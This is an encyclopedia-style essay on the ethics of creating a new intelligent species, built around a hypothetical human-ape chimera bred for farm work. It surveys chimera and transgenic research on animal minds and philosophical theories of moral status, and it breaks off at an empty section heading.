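# Creating a new intelligent species: moral status, rights and the fixing of a creature's goals

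## What is meant by creating a new intelligent species?

Creating a new intelligent species means using technology to make a kind of thinking being that did not exist before, and choosing at least some of its abilities and desires. Biologists already make animals that carry human genes or cells, but nobody has yet made one with anything like a human mind. The ethical questions are therefore mostly about beings that might be made in the future, and much of the argument relies on imagined cases.

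Suppose a company wants cheap farm labour. Over many generations it breeds chimpanzees that like repetitive outdoor work. Then it adds human stem cells to their embryos, so that much of each animal's brain grows from human cells. The adults have roughly the mind of a ten-year-old child. They can talk, remember last year's harvest, look forward to the next one, and recognise when someone has broken a promise to them. They also love hoeing, become restless after a day without it, and have never asked to leave.

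This farm-work creature raises three questions. The first is what people owe it, and whether they should treat it more like livestock or more like a child. The second is whether its love of hoeing is really its own, given that its creators gave it that love for their own benefit. The third is whether the creators may make the love permanent, so that neither the creature nor its descendants could ever lose it. Fixing a being's basic desires in this way is called goal lock-in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, discussed a version of the problem for artificial minds in a 2005 lecture. Answering one of the three questions does not settle the others. Someone could grant the creature every protection that a child has and still see nothing wrong with giving it a taste for hoeing.

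### Chimeras, hybrids, transgenic animals and uplift

The farm-work creature is a chimera, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* (2009) defines as an individual whose cells have different embryonic origins. Taken strictly, this definition covers most people. For instance, a pregnant woman acquires cells from her fetus, and two early embryos occasionally fuse in the womb and grow into one child with two genotypes. The best-known laboratory example is the geep, which researchers made in the 1980s by fusing a sheep embryo with a goat embryo. It has wool on some parts of its body and hair on others. In the ethical debate, "chimera" nearly always means only an animal that contains human cells.

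A hybrid has genetic material from two species in every cell, as a mule does from a horse and a donkey. Researchers make a transgenic animal by giving it one or a few genes from another species, so it stays much closer to an ordinary member of its own. Some laboratory mice, for example, carry human genes for the proteins by which immune cells recognise the body's own tissue, and researchers use them to study human immune responses in a living animal. Uplift, a term from science fiction, is the goal of raising an animal species to human-like intelligence by any technical means. The standard examples are the chimpanzees and dolphins in David Brin's novels, who crew spaceships alongside humans. Popular writing often calls all of these creatures hybrids, but they differ in a way that matters once they have young.

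A chimera cannot pass on its mixture of cells, because each egg or sperm descends from only one of its cell lines. Mouse geneticists rely on this. They insert engineered stem cells into a mouse embryo and raise the chimeric mouse. If its eggs or sperm descend from the engineered cells, they can breed from it to get ordinary, non-chimeric mice with the alteration in every cell. Similarly, two farm-work creatures whose eggs and sperm came from ape cells would have chimpanzee young. These might well enjoy hoeing, because the company bred that into the ape line, but they would not have the mind of a ten-year-old. If the eggs and sperm all came from the human cells, the young would be human. The company would therefore have to make every worker in the laboratory, and would have something closer to a product line than a species, unless it used changes that pass from parent to offspring, as the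 changes in a transgenic animal can.

### Why "species" has no single definition

Biologists have more than twenty definitions of "species" in serious use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. The biological concept defines a species as a group of organisms that can interbreed and have fertile offspring. The phylogenetic concept defines it as a group with a unique shared ancestry, and the ecological concept defines it as a group that occupies its own niche. These definitions can group the same organisms differently. The biological concept, probably the one most people learn at school, excludes all organisms that reproduce asexually, which is the most common form of reproduction on Earth.

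Many biologists and philosophers think of a species as a lineage, something like a family, because evolution makes it hard to find an essence, a trait that all members of a species have and no other organism has. Mutation and random drift can remove a trait from later members of a species, and unrelated species that face similar pressures can evolve the same trait, as primates and pandas both evolved opposable thumbs. If a species is a lineage, membership depends on descent rather than resemblance, just as a boy's best friend may look exactly like him without being his brother. On this view, any member of the lineage *Homo sapiens* is human, even one born without reason or a moral sense.

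The farm-work creature doesn't fit any of these definitions of a species well. Its cells come from two lineages, it has no settled niche except the one the company built for it, and its young, if it had any, would not be creatures of its kind. *Crossing species boundaries* (2003), by Robert and Baylis, an early and much-discussed article on human-animal mixtures, uses the difficulty of defining species as the starting point for a critique of attempts to forbid such mixtures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chimeras describes a limit to this critique. People also disagree about how to define death, or the difference between killing and letting die, but nobody concludes that these things are morally irrelevant. Vagueness about species shows that a ban needs a better reason than "it crosses the line", but doesn't settle whether there is one.

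If a species is a lineage, it can also start with very few members. The marbled crayfish, an all-female animal that clones itself, turned up in the German aquarium trade in 1995. Its closest relative is the slough crayfish of Florida and Georgia, which has two sexes. *The marbled crayfish as a paradigm for saltational speciation by autopolyploidy* (Vogt, Falckenhayn and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the two are still one species. Slough crayfish males mated with marbled females in 15 of 21 trials. Four of the resulting clutches grew into juveniles, and all 172 young examined were female, with genetic markers that matched the mother's and showed no contribution from the father. The team also compared complete mitochondrial genomes (the small set of genes passed down through the mother) from two laboratory lines, a German lake and Madagascar, and found them identical. They concluded that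 every known marbled crayfish apparently descends from a "single clone or single individual". The lineage may have begun in an aquarium, when a sudden heat or cold shock left a developing egg with three sets of chromosomes instead of two. The animal now has its own scientific name, and *Procambarus virginalis Lyko, 2017* lists wild populations in 17 countries.

The same thing has happened through hybridization in whiptail lizards. *Speciation by hybridization* (Barley and Cole, 2025) describes thirteen all-female species in North America. Such a species can arise in one generation, when a male and a female of different sexual species mate and their daughter clones herself. The parents' lineages had been separate for some 15 to 25 million years. Three of the thirteen arose in captivity at an American research institute, where staff simply kept lizards of different species together. Three hybrid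 females founded one of these species, and as few as two may have founded another. A prominent systematist once told Cole that such animals did not fit the accepted ideas on speciation, "so we will ignore them", and biologists still argue over how to classify them.

Neither case applies directly to an ape. The crayfish and lizards clone themselves and need no mate, whereas a lone ape-like founder would leave no descendants unless its creators copied it or made it a partner, which they could do. An animal can be identified as the first member of a species only in retrospect. The first marbled crayfish founded a species because her descendants survived and stayed separate. Had she died without young, nobody would call her a species. The first two ethical questions about the farm-work creature do not depend on whether it founds a species, because they apply to a single individual. Only the third,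 about permanent desires, also concerns its descendants.

### What it wants, what is good for it, and what it may claim

The moral terms are more settled than the biological ones. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal whose suffering we have some reason to avoid for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on others. Full moral status is the highest degree, which a normal adult human has. It brings a very strong presumption against killing its holder, experimenting on it or making it suffer, so strong that one may not kill one such being to save several others. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help such beings and to treat them fairly. All beings with full status have it equally. Philosophers have long disputed which features confer it.

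Philosophers use "person" to mean a being of any species with enough self-awareness, rationality, autonomy and related capacities. This is easily confused with "moral person", which some writers use for anything with full moral status. Most people think a newborn baby has full moral status, though it has few of these capacities. Autonomy means governing oneself by desires and reasons that are, in the relevant sense, one's own, and much of the argument about designed creatures is about what that sense is.

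A being can have full moral status without having full control over its life. Most people would say that a seven-year-old has full moral status, yet adults may overrule her for her own good. The farm-work creature, with the mind of a ten-year-old, could also have full moral status while a guardian managed its money and spoke to its doctor. But the comparison weakens over time, because a guardian can defend overruling a child by pointing to the adult she will become, whereas the creature is already an adult.

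A preference is something a being wants, whether or not getting it would be good for that being. A being has an interest in whatever makes its life go better or worse, whether or not it has noticed. A tractor has no interests, because even breaking down isn't bad for the tractor. A right is a claim on other people. If they ignore it without sufficient justification, they wrong the holder and don't merely do something regrettable.

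Arguments about designed creatures often confuse preferences, interests and rights. If a creature designed for farm work wants to keep hoeing in the afternoon heat, it has a preference. If the heat is damaging its kidneys, it also has an interest in stopping, though it may feel no urge to. And it may have a right not to be sold to a laboratory, even if it has never thought about laboratories and would agree to go. It might also have an interest in learning to read without having a right to be taught by any particular person.

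The company's obvious defence is that the creatures are happy, so nobody is wronging them. This assumes that a creature whose preferences are satisfied has a good life, and that a creature with a good life has no claim that is being violated. Both assumptions may be right, but each needs an argument. Critics of the company can also make a mistake here. The company's having installed the love of hoeing doesn't show that the love counts for nothing, because the creature would still be miserable if someone took away the hoe.

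A creature's moral status gives everyone, including strangers, reasons not to harm it. A parent has these reasons not to harm her child and additional ones because she is the parent, but the additional reasons don't show that her child has a higher moral status than the child next door. If making a creature is anything like having a child, the company could owe the farm-work creature a good deal that the rest of us don't, whatever the creature's moral status.

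### Where the question came from

Novelists took up this subject long before scientists did. The title page of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) quotes Adam's complaint to God in Milton, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay", and that complaint is still central to the debate. H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896) extended the subject to animals. Its shipwrecked narrator finds an island full of humanoid creatures that Moreau has made from animals by vivisection. They recite a Law that forbids them to behave like animals, but they eventually revert. Later science fiction tended to assume that animals made intelligent would be property. In Cordwainer Smith's stories, for example, the "underpeople" exist to serve humans. Brin wrote his Uplift novels, the first of which appeared in 1980, partly to challenge that assumption. In them, the older alien races keep the species they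 have uplifted indentured for a hundred thousand years, while humans give their chimpanzees and dolphins nearly equal civil rights.

The academic debate over human-animal chimeras, nicknamed "the other stem cell debate", took off in 1998, when James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated five lines of human embryonic stem cells. These cells can turn into any tissue of the body and renew themselves indefinitely, and they widened the range of chimeras that a laboratory could make. In 1994, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health had already unanimously opposed making human-animal chimeras, even though it endorsed a wide range of research on human embryos and accepted research on animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several later advisory bodies took a similar position, which suggests that mixing humans and animals troubled them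 for some reason beyond the usual worries about embryos and laboratory animals.

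## How far has biology come in changing animal minds?

The Russian biologist Ilya Ivanov tried to make a human-ape hybrid by artificial insemination about seventy years before researchers had human embryonic stem cells. He was the leading authority on the technique and had used it to breed horses and to cross zebras with donkeys and bison with cows. In 1910 he told a congress of zoologists in Graz that it might also produce a cross between a human and an ape. In the mid-1920s the Soviet government gave him $10,000 for the attempt, and the Institut Pasteur in Paris offered him the use of its chimpanzee station in French Guinea.

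According to a popular story, Stalin wanted an army of ape-men. Scientific American's *Scientific Ethics and Stalin's Ape-Man Superwarriors* found no evidence for this. The historian Alexander Etkind, in *Beyond eugenics* (2008), considers three other possible motives for trying to cross humans with apes. A hybrid would have helped Bolshevik propaganda against religion. The project's expedition would also bring back apes for the rejuvenation treatments then fashionable among the Soviet elite. And some officials may have hoped that hybrids would lead to a scientifically constructed "New Socialist Man".

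Ivanov reached Guinea in March 1926 and found that all the station's chimpanzees were too young to breed, so he came back in November to catch adults. According to Elhuyar, a Basque science magazine, he inseminated two females with human sperm on 28 February 1927 and a third on 25 June. All three died on the way to France or after arriving there, and none was pregnant. Other accounts differ on the details, but none records a pregnancy. Scientific American describes a single trip of about a month, and Popular Science says he left with 20 chimpanzees rather than 13.

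Ivanov also planned to inseminate women in Guinea with chimpanzee sperm without telling them, under cover of medical examinations. The colonial authorities refused, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences withdrew its support when it learned of the plan. He later found women in the Soviet Union who agreed to take part, but the only adult ape available, an orangutan called Tarzan, died of a brain haemorrhage before the experiment could start. The secret police arrested Ivanov in December 1930, and he died in exile in Kazakhstan in 1932.

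Three inseminations are too few to show that the cross is impossible. When breeders inseminate guanacos (relatives of the llama) with camel sperm, a cross that can produce live young, only about one attempt in six leads to a pregnancy. If humans and chimpanzees were equally compatible, three attempts would all fail about 58% of the time. James Mallet, a Harvard biologist who works on hybridization, told Popular Science that a human-chimpanzee hybrid is theoretically possible but highly unlikely, because the two lineages separated roughly six million years ago. Time apart is only a rough guide, though, since the parents of some whiptail lizard species came from lineages that had been separate for more than twice as long.

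Hybridization would be a poor way to design a mind, because a creator could not choose which traits came from which parent. More recently, researchers have instead added human cells or genes to animals, which gives them some control over what changes.

### Human cells in animal brains

Besides neurons, the brain contains glia, which don't carry its fast electrical signals. One type of glia, the astrocyte, regulates synapses (the connections between neurons), and human astrocytes are larger and more complex than those of mice. Han, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning*, transplanted human precursors of glia into the forebrains of mice. The mice with human cells learned better when tested on finding the exit of a maze, noticing that an object had moved, and fearing a place or a tone that came with a shock.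 Their synapses also strengthened much more after repeated use, a change that neuroscientists regard as a basis of memory.

The team transplanted mouse glia into other mice, which showed no improvement. This rules out surgery, or extra cells of any kind, as the cause of the effect. The human astrocytes seem to have worked by releasing a signalling molecule that made the connections between mouse neurons more responsive. So the learning was still done by mouse neurons in a mouse-sized brain, and the mice got better at things that mice already do.

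A later experiment gives reason for caution about maze scores. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* (2022) describes mice that received human glial cells, some of which carried a mutation that causes inherited Alzheimer's disease. The human cells survived for at least 18 months. The mutation was associated with better spatial learning and memory, especially in males. This would be surprising if a mouse's score reflected how well its human cells would serve a person. The paper also urges caution in interpreting such transplants.

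Human neurons can also join an animal's brain. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) used organoids, small clumps of tissue that are grown from human stem cells and, in this case, resemble the developing cortex. They injected these into the part of the cortex that handles touch, in rats three to seven days old that lacked the immune cells to reject them. The rats' age mattered because their own nerve fibres had not yet finished connecting to that area and could still grow into the graft.

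Two months later, brain scans showed a graft in 81% of 72 animals. Over three months the grafts grew ninefold in volume. Rat blood vessels grew into them, and the human neurons became much larger than neurons from the same batch grown in a dish, with about six times the total branch length. When the researchers moved the whiskers of three rats, about 54% of the human neurons they were recording fired more. The human neurons also sent fibres to several regions of the rat brain and could make rat neurons respond.

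The team then tested whether the human tissue could influence behaviour. They gave some organoids a gene that makes neurons fire under blue light, and ran an optical fibre into the graft. A rat got water if it licked a spout under blue light, but not under red light. On the first day the rats licked equally under both. By day 15, eight of the nine rats with light-sensitive grafts had learned to lick more under blue, but none of the nine control rats, whose grafts did not respond to light, had.

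This is strong evidence that human neurons can send a rat a signal it can use, but much weaker evidence that the human tissue was doing any thinking. When the researchers made the neurons fire, activity rose in several of the rat's own brain regions involved in motivation, so the graft may have served mainly as a cue that the rest of the brain learned to interpret. The graft also lacked the layers of a normal cortex and the cells that inhibit other neurons, and its neurons tended to fire together in bursts. Revah and colleagues found no movement or memory deficits in the rats and did not report that the animals had become more intelligent. *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology*, a review from September 2026, describes similar results from other laboratories, in which transplanted organoids exchange signals with the host's brain and mature further than they would in a dish.

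### Human cells in early embryos

A transplant into a newborn puts human cells in one part of the brain. Stem cells added to an embryo a few days old could in principle end up throughout the body, including most of the brain. The imagined company made its farm workers this way.

In the closest real experiment, Tan and colleagues (2021) injected 25 human stem cells into each of a group of macaque embryos six days after fertilisation and kept the embryos in dishes (*Chimeric contribution of human extended pluripotent stem cells to monkey embryos ex vivo*). A day later, 132 embryos contained human cells. On day ten, 103 were still developing, and by day 19 only three were. An embryo of that age has no brain, so the experiment provides no evidence about the mind of a human-monkey chimera. It showed that some human cells can survive and multiply beside a monkey's for almost two weeks. The team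 used a kind of stem cell that can form both the embryo and the tissues that support it. According to *Towards human organ generation using interspecies blastocyst complementation*, a 2023 review, human cells of this kind were about 20 times as good at joining mouse embryos as an earlier kind, though the human share in ordinary mouse embryos has generally remained low.

No such monkey embryo has gone to term, but pigs carrying monkey cells have been born. *Domesticated cynomolgus monkey embryonic stem cells* (2019) reports the birth of ten piglets from embryos that had received monkey stem cells. Only two were chimeras, and monkey cells made up between about one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of the cells in their tissues. All ten piglets died within a week. Since eight were not chimeras, the monkey cells can't be the whole explanation.

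Work on human-pig embryos has gone further by making room for the human cells. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Generation of a humanized mesonephros in pigs from induced pluripotent stem cells via embryo complementation*, disabled two genes that a pig embryo needs to grow kidneys, and altered the human stem cells to compete and survive better. They transferred 1,820 embryos to 13 sows and collected five at up to 28 days. In these five, 50 to 60% of the cells in an early form of the kidney were human, but the brain and spinal cord contained very few human cells. In June 2025 Lai Liangxue, who works on the same project, told a stem cell conference that his group had grown pig embryos with human cells in their hearts, and that the embryos survived for 21 days.

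Researchers do this work to grow organs for transplant, so they consider a human cell in the pig's brain a fault. In principle, someone could instead disable the genes that build the pig's forebrain and let human cells form it. We would learn far more about human-animal minds from such an animal than from a pig with a human kidney, but most organ researchers are trying not to make one.

### Human genes in monkeys and mice

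Adding a gene changes less than adding cells, but the change reaches every cell. *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with a gene that affects brain size. People who inherit a broken copy from each parent have very small brains. The team, based mainly in Kunming, China, used a virus to insert between two and nine human copies into newly fertilised monkey eggs, and produced eleven transgenic monkeys over two generations. Only five survived infancy. A twin pregnancy ended prematurely, one infant died at 76 days, and the researchers killed three fetuses that had inherited the gene from one of the males, to study their brains.

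The transgenic monkeys' brains developed slowly. Their cortical grey matter reached its peak volume an average of 164 days later than in ordinary monkeys. In tissue from one infant, about 10% of the cells examined were mature neurons, compared with 40 to 60% in ordinary infants of the same age. Human brains also mature slowly compared with those of other primates, a retention of juvenile traits that biologists call neoteny. In a memory test, each monkey saw a coloured shape, waited up to 32 seconds, and then had to pick it out. The transgenic monkeys got more right at every delay and answered faster. Shi and colleagues speculate that slower development left the monkeys' brains open to learning for longer.

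This is probably the best-known claim that a human gene has made a primate cleverer, and there are several reasons to treat it as preliminary:

- The groups were tiny. The brain scans compared five transgenic monkeys with six ordinary ones, and a general check of behaviour, which found no differences, compared four with four.
- Three of the five were twins, and all five came by caesarean about a week early, whereas the ordinary monkeys were single births at full term. This could account for some of the early difference in size.
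- The monkeys kept their own version of the gene and made far more of the protein than normal. The design cannot separate the effect of the human sequence from that of the extra protein, so extra copies of the monkey gene might have done the same.
- Their brains did not end up larger, which was the effect one would most expect from this gene.

A second Kunming experiment gives the slow-development result some support. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, inserted *SRGAP2C*, a human-only gene that arose by duplication about 2.4 million years ago. They transferred embryos to 42 surrogate mothers, of which 11 became pregnant, and scanned four transgenic monkeys and four ordinary ones up to the age of three. The transgenic monkeys' brains were smaller at three months but were still growing at the end of the study, after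 the ordinary monkeys' brains had peaked. The transgenic monkeys also planned and carried out movements better. Human carers raised both groups, so being raised by humans can't explain the differences. However, the transgenic infants were again lighter, and four animals per group is a very small sample.

Another gene that only humans have, *ARHGAP11B*, does seem to enlarge a primate's brain. Heide and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset*, put it into marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is normally almost smooth. The fetuses developed a larger cortex with folds, and more of the cells that produce neurons. The researchers removed the fetuses by caesarean about two thirds of the way through pregnancy and let none be born, because they could not predict how the gene would affect a living animal's mind. So nobody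 knows whether a marmoset with this cortex would behave differently.

Two mouse experiments from 2025 changed much smaller stretches of DNA. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima and colleagues replaced one building block of a protein that helps neurons process genetic messages. Nearly all living humans have the new version, while Neanderthals had the same version as mice. The altered pups made different ultrasonic calls when separated from their mothers, and adult males made different calls when courting. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu and colleagues gave mice the human version of HARE5, a switch that controls when and how strongly a nearby gene is active in the developing brain. These mice grew brains about 6.5% larger, with more neurons in the cortex. Neither experiment produced a mouse that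 can speak or reason, and brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence.

### What stands in the way

The most immediate barrier for embryo chimeras is that the human cells die. Aksoy, Rognard and colleagues (2020), in *Apoptosis, G1 Phase Stall, and Premature Differentiation Account for Low Chimeric Competence*, attribute the poor performance of human and rhesus monkey stem cells in other species' embryos to the cells' tendency to self-destruct, stall before copying their DNA, and start turning into specialised cells too early. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Human embryonic stem cells contribute to embryonic and extraembryonic lineages*, partly overcame the first problem by blocking self-destruction, which allowed human cells to join a mouse embryo. Even if the cells survive, they might not build a working brain.

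One reason is that human cells develop at a human pace. A mouse is ready for birth about 20 days after fertilisation, when a human embryo has not finished forming the tube that becomes its brain and spinal cord. Transplanted cells don't have to be ready by the animal's birth, but they still develop slowly. After seven or eight months of growth, the cells that Revah and colleagues put into rats had patterns of gene activity most like those of a human brain late in pregnancy. Rats live for two or three years, so if the cells keep developing at that pace, a rat will die of old age when its human neurons are only as mature as a toddler's.

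Skull size also limits how far a graft can grow. An adult rat's brain weighs about two grams and a human's about 1,300, so a graft in a rat cannot get close to the size of a human brain, and as it grows, it crowds out tissue the rat needs to survive. Even a macaque's brain weighs only about 90 grams. A much larger brain would need a larger skull, a birth canal wide enough to deliver it, and a mother able to feed it through pregnancy.

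Another difficulty is that no single gene accounts for human intelligence. In *After many a summer dies the swan*, a commentary on the *MCPH1* monkeys, Wu (2019) asks how many gene replacements it would take before a chimpanzee could ride a subway train without causing a panic. Sequencing has found millions of differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes, but it doesn't show which ones matter. Breaking *MCPH1* shrinks a human brain, yet adding the human version did not enlarge a monkey's, so the effect of breaking a gene can be a misleading guide to the effect of adding it. A creator would probably have to change many genes together, which is slow in primates because a rhesus monkey takes four or five years to produce the next generation.

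Most of these barriers are lower in apes. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, its pregnancy lasts about eight months, and its lineage is far closer to ours than the rhesus monkey's, which separated about 25 million years ago. But researchers have avoided apes. Shi and colleagues say the rhesus monkey's distance from humans eases ethical concerns, and they exclude apes from the transgenic primates they recommend for research. Funding rules and research guidelines also discourage such work. Nobody has made anything like the farm-work creature, but this is partly because the researchers best placed to try have chosen not to, so it doesn't prove that such a creature can't be made.

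So far, researchers have made mice that learn a maze faster, rats that respond to signals from human neurons, and monkeys that remember a shape somewhat better after half a minute. None of these animals has shown language, long-term planning or an understanding of promises, and the experiments give no reason to think that any of them is close to being a person. Nor has anyone used human cells or genes to give an animal a new, lasting desire like the love of hoeing. The rats that learned to lick under blue light did so to get water, which rats already want. Breeders, without using human cells, have changed what animals want far more than any of these experiments have.

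## What would give such a creature moral status?

The mice, rats and monkeys in these experiments are still recognisable as such, and few people think that their human cells or genes have changed what we owe them. The moral status of the farm-work creature would be harder to judge. Its mother is an ape, its brain grew largely from human cells, and it has roughly the mind of a ten-year-old. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts matters.

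Most theories base a being's moral status on its species, its ability to feel, its higher cognitive capacities, or its relationships with others. Newborn babies and ordinary chimpanzees are useful comparisons because the theories disagree about them too.

| Possible ground of moral status | Newborn baby | Ordinary chimpanzee | Farm-work creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being human | Has it | Lacks it | Unclear |
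| Being able to feel | Has it | Has it | Has it |
| Higher cognitive capacities | Has only the potential | Has some of them | Has them |
| Relationships with people | Usually has them | Depends on where it lives | Depends on how the company raises it |

Sentience is the least demanding of these grounds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, define it as the capacity for experiences such as pain. They distinguish it from sapience, a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. The farm-work creature can suffer if a chimpanzee can. A pig can suffer too, so if sentience is all that matters, the creature has no higher status than a pig. This means that either we treat pigs very badly or moral status depends on more than sentience.

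Philosophers who want a more demanding ground usually choose a cognitive capacity, but they disagree about which one. In the survey of proposals in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (Clarke and Savulescu, 2021), Warren Quinn suggests the ability to will, Peter Singer stresses planning for the future, Jeff McMahan suggests self-awareness, and Agnieszka Jaworska suggests the capacity to care. The farm-work creature seems to pass all of these tests, since it looks forward to the next harvest, knows when someone has broken a promise to it, and cares about hoeing. McMahan imagined an almost identical animal, a "superchimp" that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old human. Clarke and Savulescu share his intuition that it would have the same moral status as a child of that age.

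Theories that base moral status on relationships disagree about whether those relationships must actually exist. Thaddeus Metz requires only the capacity to take part in communal relationships, and a creature that talks and understands promises has that capacity. On other theories, a being gains status by actually standing in the right relation to someone who already has it, as a baby does to its parents. A creature raised by a foster family would then have moral status, while an identical one that grew up alone might not, even though it would need protection more. This is a serious weakness because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on chimeras warns, humans and chimpanzees might both reject a thorough mixture of the two.

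### DeGrazia's borderline persons

According to the same entry, the philosopher David DeGrazia bases personhood on seven properties rather than a single capacity: self-awareness, rationality, autonomy, the ability to act intentionally, command of language, sociability and moral agency. This is separate from legal personhood, which even companies have. He thinks a being is a person if it has enough of these properties to a sufficient degree, but he gives no exact threshold. The vagueness matters in practice. *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs* reports that one group of bioethicists found that theories of this kind gave no clear answer about killing human-primate chimeras for transplants.

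Great apes have many of these properties. They plan, react to mirrors in ways that suggest awareness of their own bodies, know their rank in the group, and pass on knowledge. They sometimes help others in ways that neither training nor instinct seems to explain. But untrained apes lack language, and mainly for this reason DeGrazia calls them borderline persons, in a grey area between persons and other animals. On his view, an ape could be a borderline person even if we knew everything about its mind, just as a man could be borderline bald even if we had counted all his hairs.

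The farm-work creature is well past the borderline because it can talk, and DeGrazia thinks normal children are much clearer cases of persons than apes are. The borderline category matters more for the animals the company would make while developing it, such as an early batch that learned a few dozen signs but never understood a promise.

What people owe a borderline person depends on why persons have a higher status than other animals. DeGrazia describes two models of this higher status. On the unequal consideration model, a person's interests count for more than an animal's interests of the same size. On the unequal interests model, equal interests count equally, but persons usually have more at stake. For example, a woman who spends a year in a cage loses her work, her friendships and her plans, while a pig caged for a year probably loses less.

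Suppose we could measure harm in units. A year in a cage does 100 units of harm to the woman and 40 to the pig, while a toothache does 10 to each. On the unequal interests model, these figures are final. Caging the woman is worse, but the toothaches are equally bad, and a person with one dose of painkiller has no reason to prefer either patient. On the unequal consideration model, we also multiply the pig's harms by some fraction, say one half. The pig's year in the cage then counts as 20 and its toothache as 5, so the woman should get the painkiller.

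DeGrazia argues that the fraction should reflect a being's cognitive, emotional and social complexity, which would put a chimpanzee's close to 1. At 0.9, its toothache would count as 9 rather than 10. On the unequal interests model, he thinks a chimpanzee's interests are nearly as weighty as ours. Either way, he concludes that borderline persons have full or nearly full moral status, and that we should treat them like children, who have full protection without full control over their lives. Under unequal consideration, the company could reduce what it owes a designed creature by making it simpler. Under unequal interests, it could also do so by making a creature that is equally clever but has less to lose.

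Critics argue that DeGrazia's view protects either nearly all vertebrates or too few humans. He rejects research on apes that carries more than minimal risk unless it might benefit the ape itself. Some philosophers think that moral status doesn't come in degrees. If they are right, every being that can feel has full status, so the same limits would apply even to guppies, and most animal research would have to stop.

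Critics ask why, if moral status comes in degrees, an ape's should be so close to ours. Even a chimpanzee that has learned some language is very different from a normal adult human, and DeGrazia himself has argued that only normal adult humans are capable of full moral agency. He could answer that an 18-month-old toddler is also a borderline person, so if the ape's status were much lower than ours, the toddler's would be too. The encyclopedia's entry replies that this argument would raise the status of more animals than he wants. A premature baby and a man in the last stages of dementia have almost none of the seven properties, yet they have full or nearly full status. If no animal may rank below a human with the same capacities, then animals with at least their capacities must have that status too, and there are a huge number of those. This is a strong objection to DeGrazia's claim about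 apes, but it doesn't affect the farm-work creature, which has more of the seven properties than any toddler.

### Does being human matter in itself?

The point about toddlers is a version of the argument from marginal cases, which goes back at least to Porphyry in the third century. The argument is meant to show that nobody can consistently believe both that all humans have full moral status and that no animals do. According to the argument, no capacity that might explain this difference belongs to all humans and only humans. Many animals share the capacities that all humans have, such as the ability to feel pain. The capacities that only humans have, such as the ability to solve complex mathematical problems, are missing in the "marginal cases", who include babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

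One response is to raise the status of animals. Another is to lower the status of some humans, but hardly anyone will accept that. Defenders of the species view instead hold that all humans have full moral status because they belong to *Homo sapiens*, whatever their capacities. This would explain why a baby, a professor and a man with dementia are moral equals. Theories based on capacities have trouble explaining this, because people differ in almost every capacity.

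It is difficult to explain why belonging to a species should matter. Bernard Williams thought that "it's a human being" gives us a reason to favour someone, whereas "he's white" does not. Clarke and Savulescu reply that it probably seems like a reason to us because we are human, and that "he's white" may seem just as compelling to a white supremacist. DeGrazia offers a harder case, *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct relative of ours that seems to have made sophisticated tools. *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* (Koplin and Wilkinson, 2019) reports that he calls it "the height of bigotry" to deny such beings moral status merely because of their species. If explorers found a surviving group with minds like ours, it is hard to believe that anyone would be morally free to farm them.

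This case shows only that being human isn't necessary for full moral status. Being human could still be sufficient, so that babies have full status because they are human and *Homo floresiensis* had it because of its mind. Combining these views would protect nearly everyone whom most people want to protect, including the farm-work creature. But it gives two unrelated explanations for the same status, and it doesn't explain why being human is enough.

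Some philosophers try to connect the two explanations by giving each being the status that suits a normal member of its kind. On this theory, a baby has full status because humans normally grow up to reason. But the theory would wrongly deny full status to the superchimp, because chimpanzees do not normally reason as a ten-year-old human does. James Rachels objected that, on this theory, a chimpanzee that learned to read and write should not go to university, because reading isn't normal for chimpanzees. The theory can't be applied to the farm-work creature until someone decides what its kind is.

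### How many human cells make a human?

If being human is what matters, the farm-work creature's moral status depends on whether it is human. Some cases are clear. Suppose researchers replaced an animal embryo's whole inner cell mass, the clump of cells that grows into the fetus, with human stem cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says the result would presumably be a human being, even though animal cells would form part of the placenta. A man with a pig's heart valve is also still human, while a few human cells don't turn a mouse into a person. Nobody has found a principled place to draw the line between the human and non-human cases.

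Defenders of the species view can't easily count only brain cells, because they believe that a baby born without most of its brain is human. Counting all cells gives strange results. A human liver weighs more than a human brain, so a pig with a wholly human liver could contain more human tissue than an ape with a wholly human brain, yet few people would give the pig the higher status. Counting genes has the same problem. The Open University's *if pig gives you new liver do you give the pig rights* mentions the proposal that moral status comes from having the genetic basis for moral agency, and raises the question of whether human genes in a human-pig chimera would count. The pig's human liver cells have all of those genes but will never develop into a brain.

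In 1998 the biologist Stuart Newman and the activist Jeremy Rifkin applied for a US patent on a broad range of human-animal chimeras, hoping either to block such research or to force the Patent Office to say which chimeras were human. The office refused the patent, partly because the application covered human beings, but gave no precise test for this. The lack of a precise test doesn't by itself refute the species view. A bigger problem is that, on this view, a creature could gain or lose full moral status through a small change in the number of human cells in its liver, which would make no difference to what it can think or feel.

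### Human-like minds and designed origins

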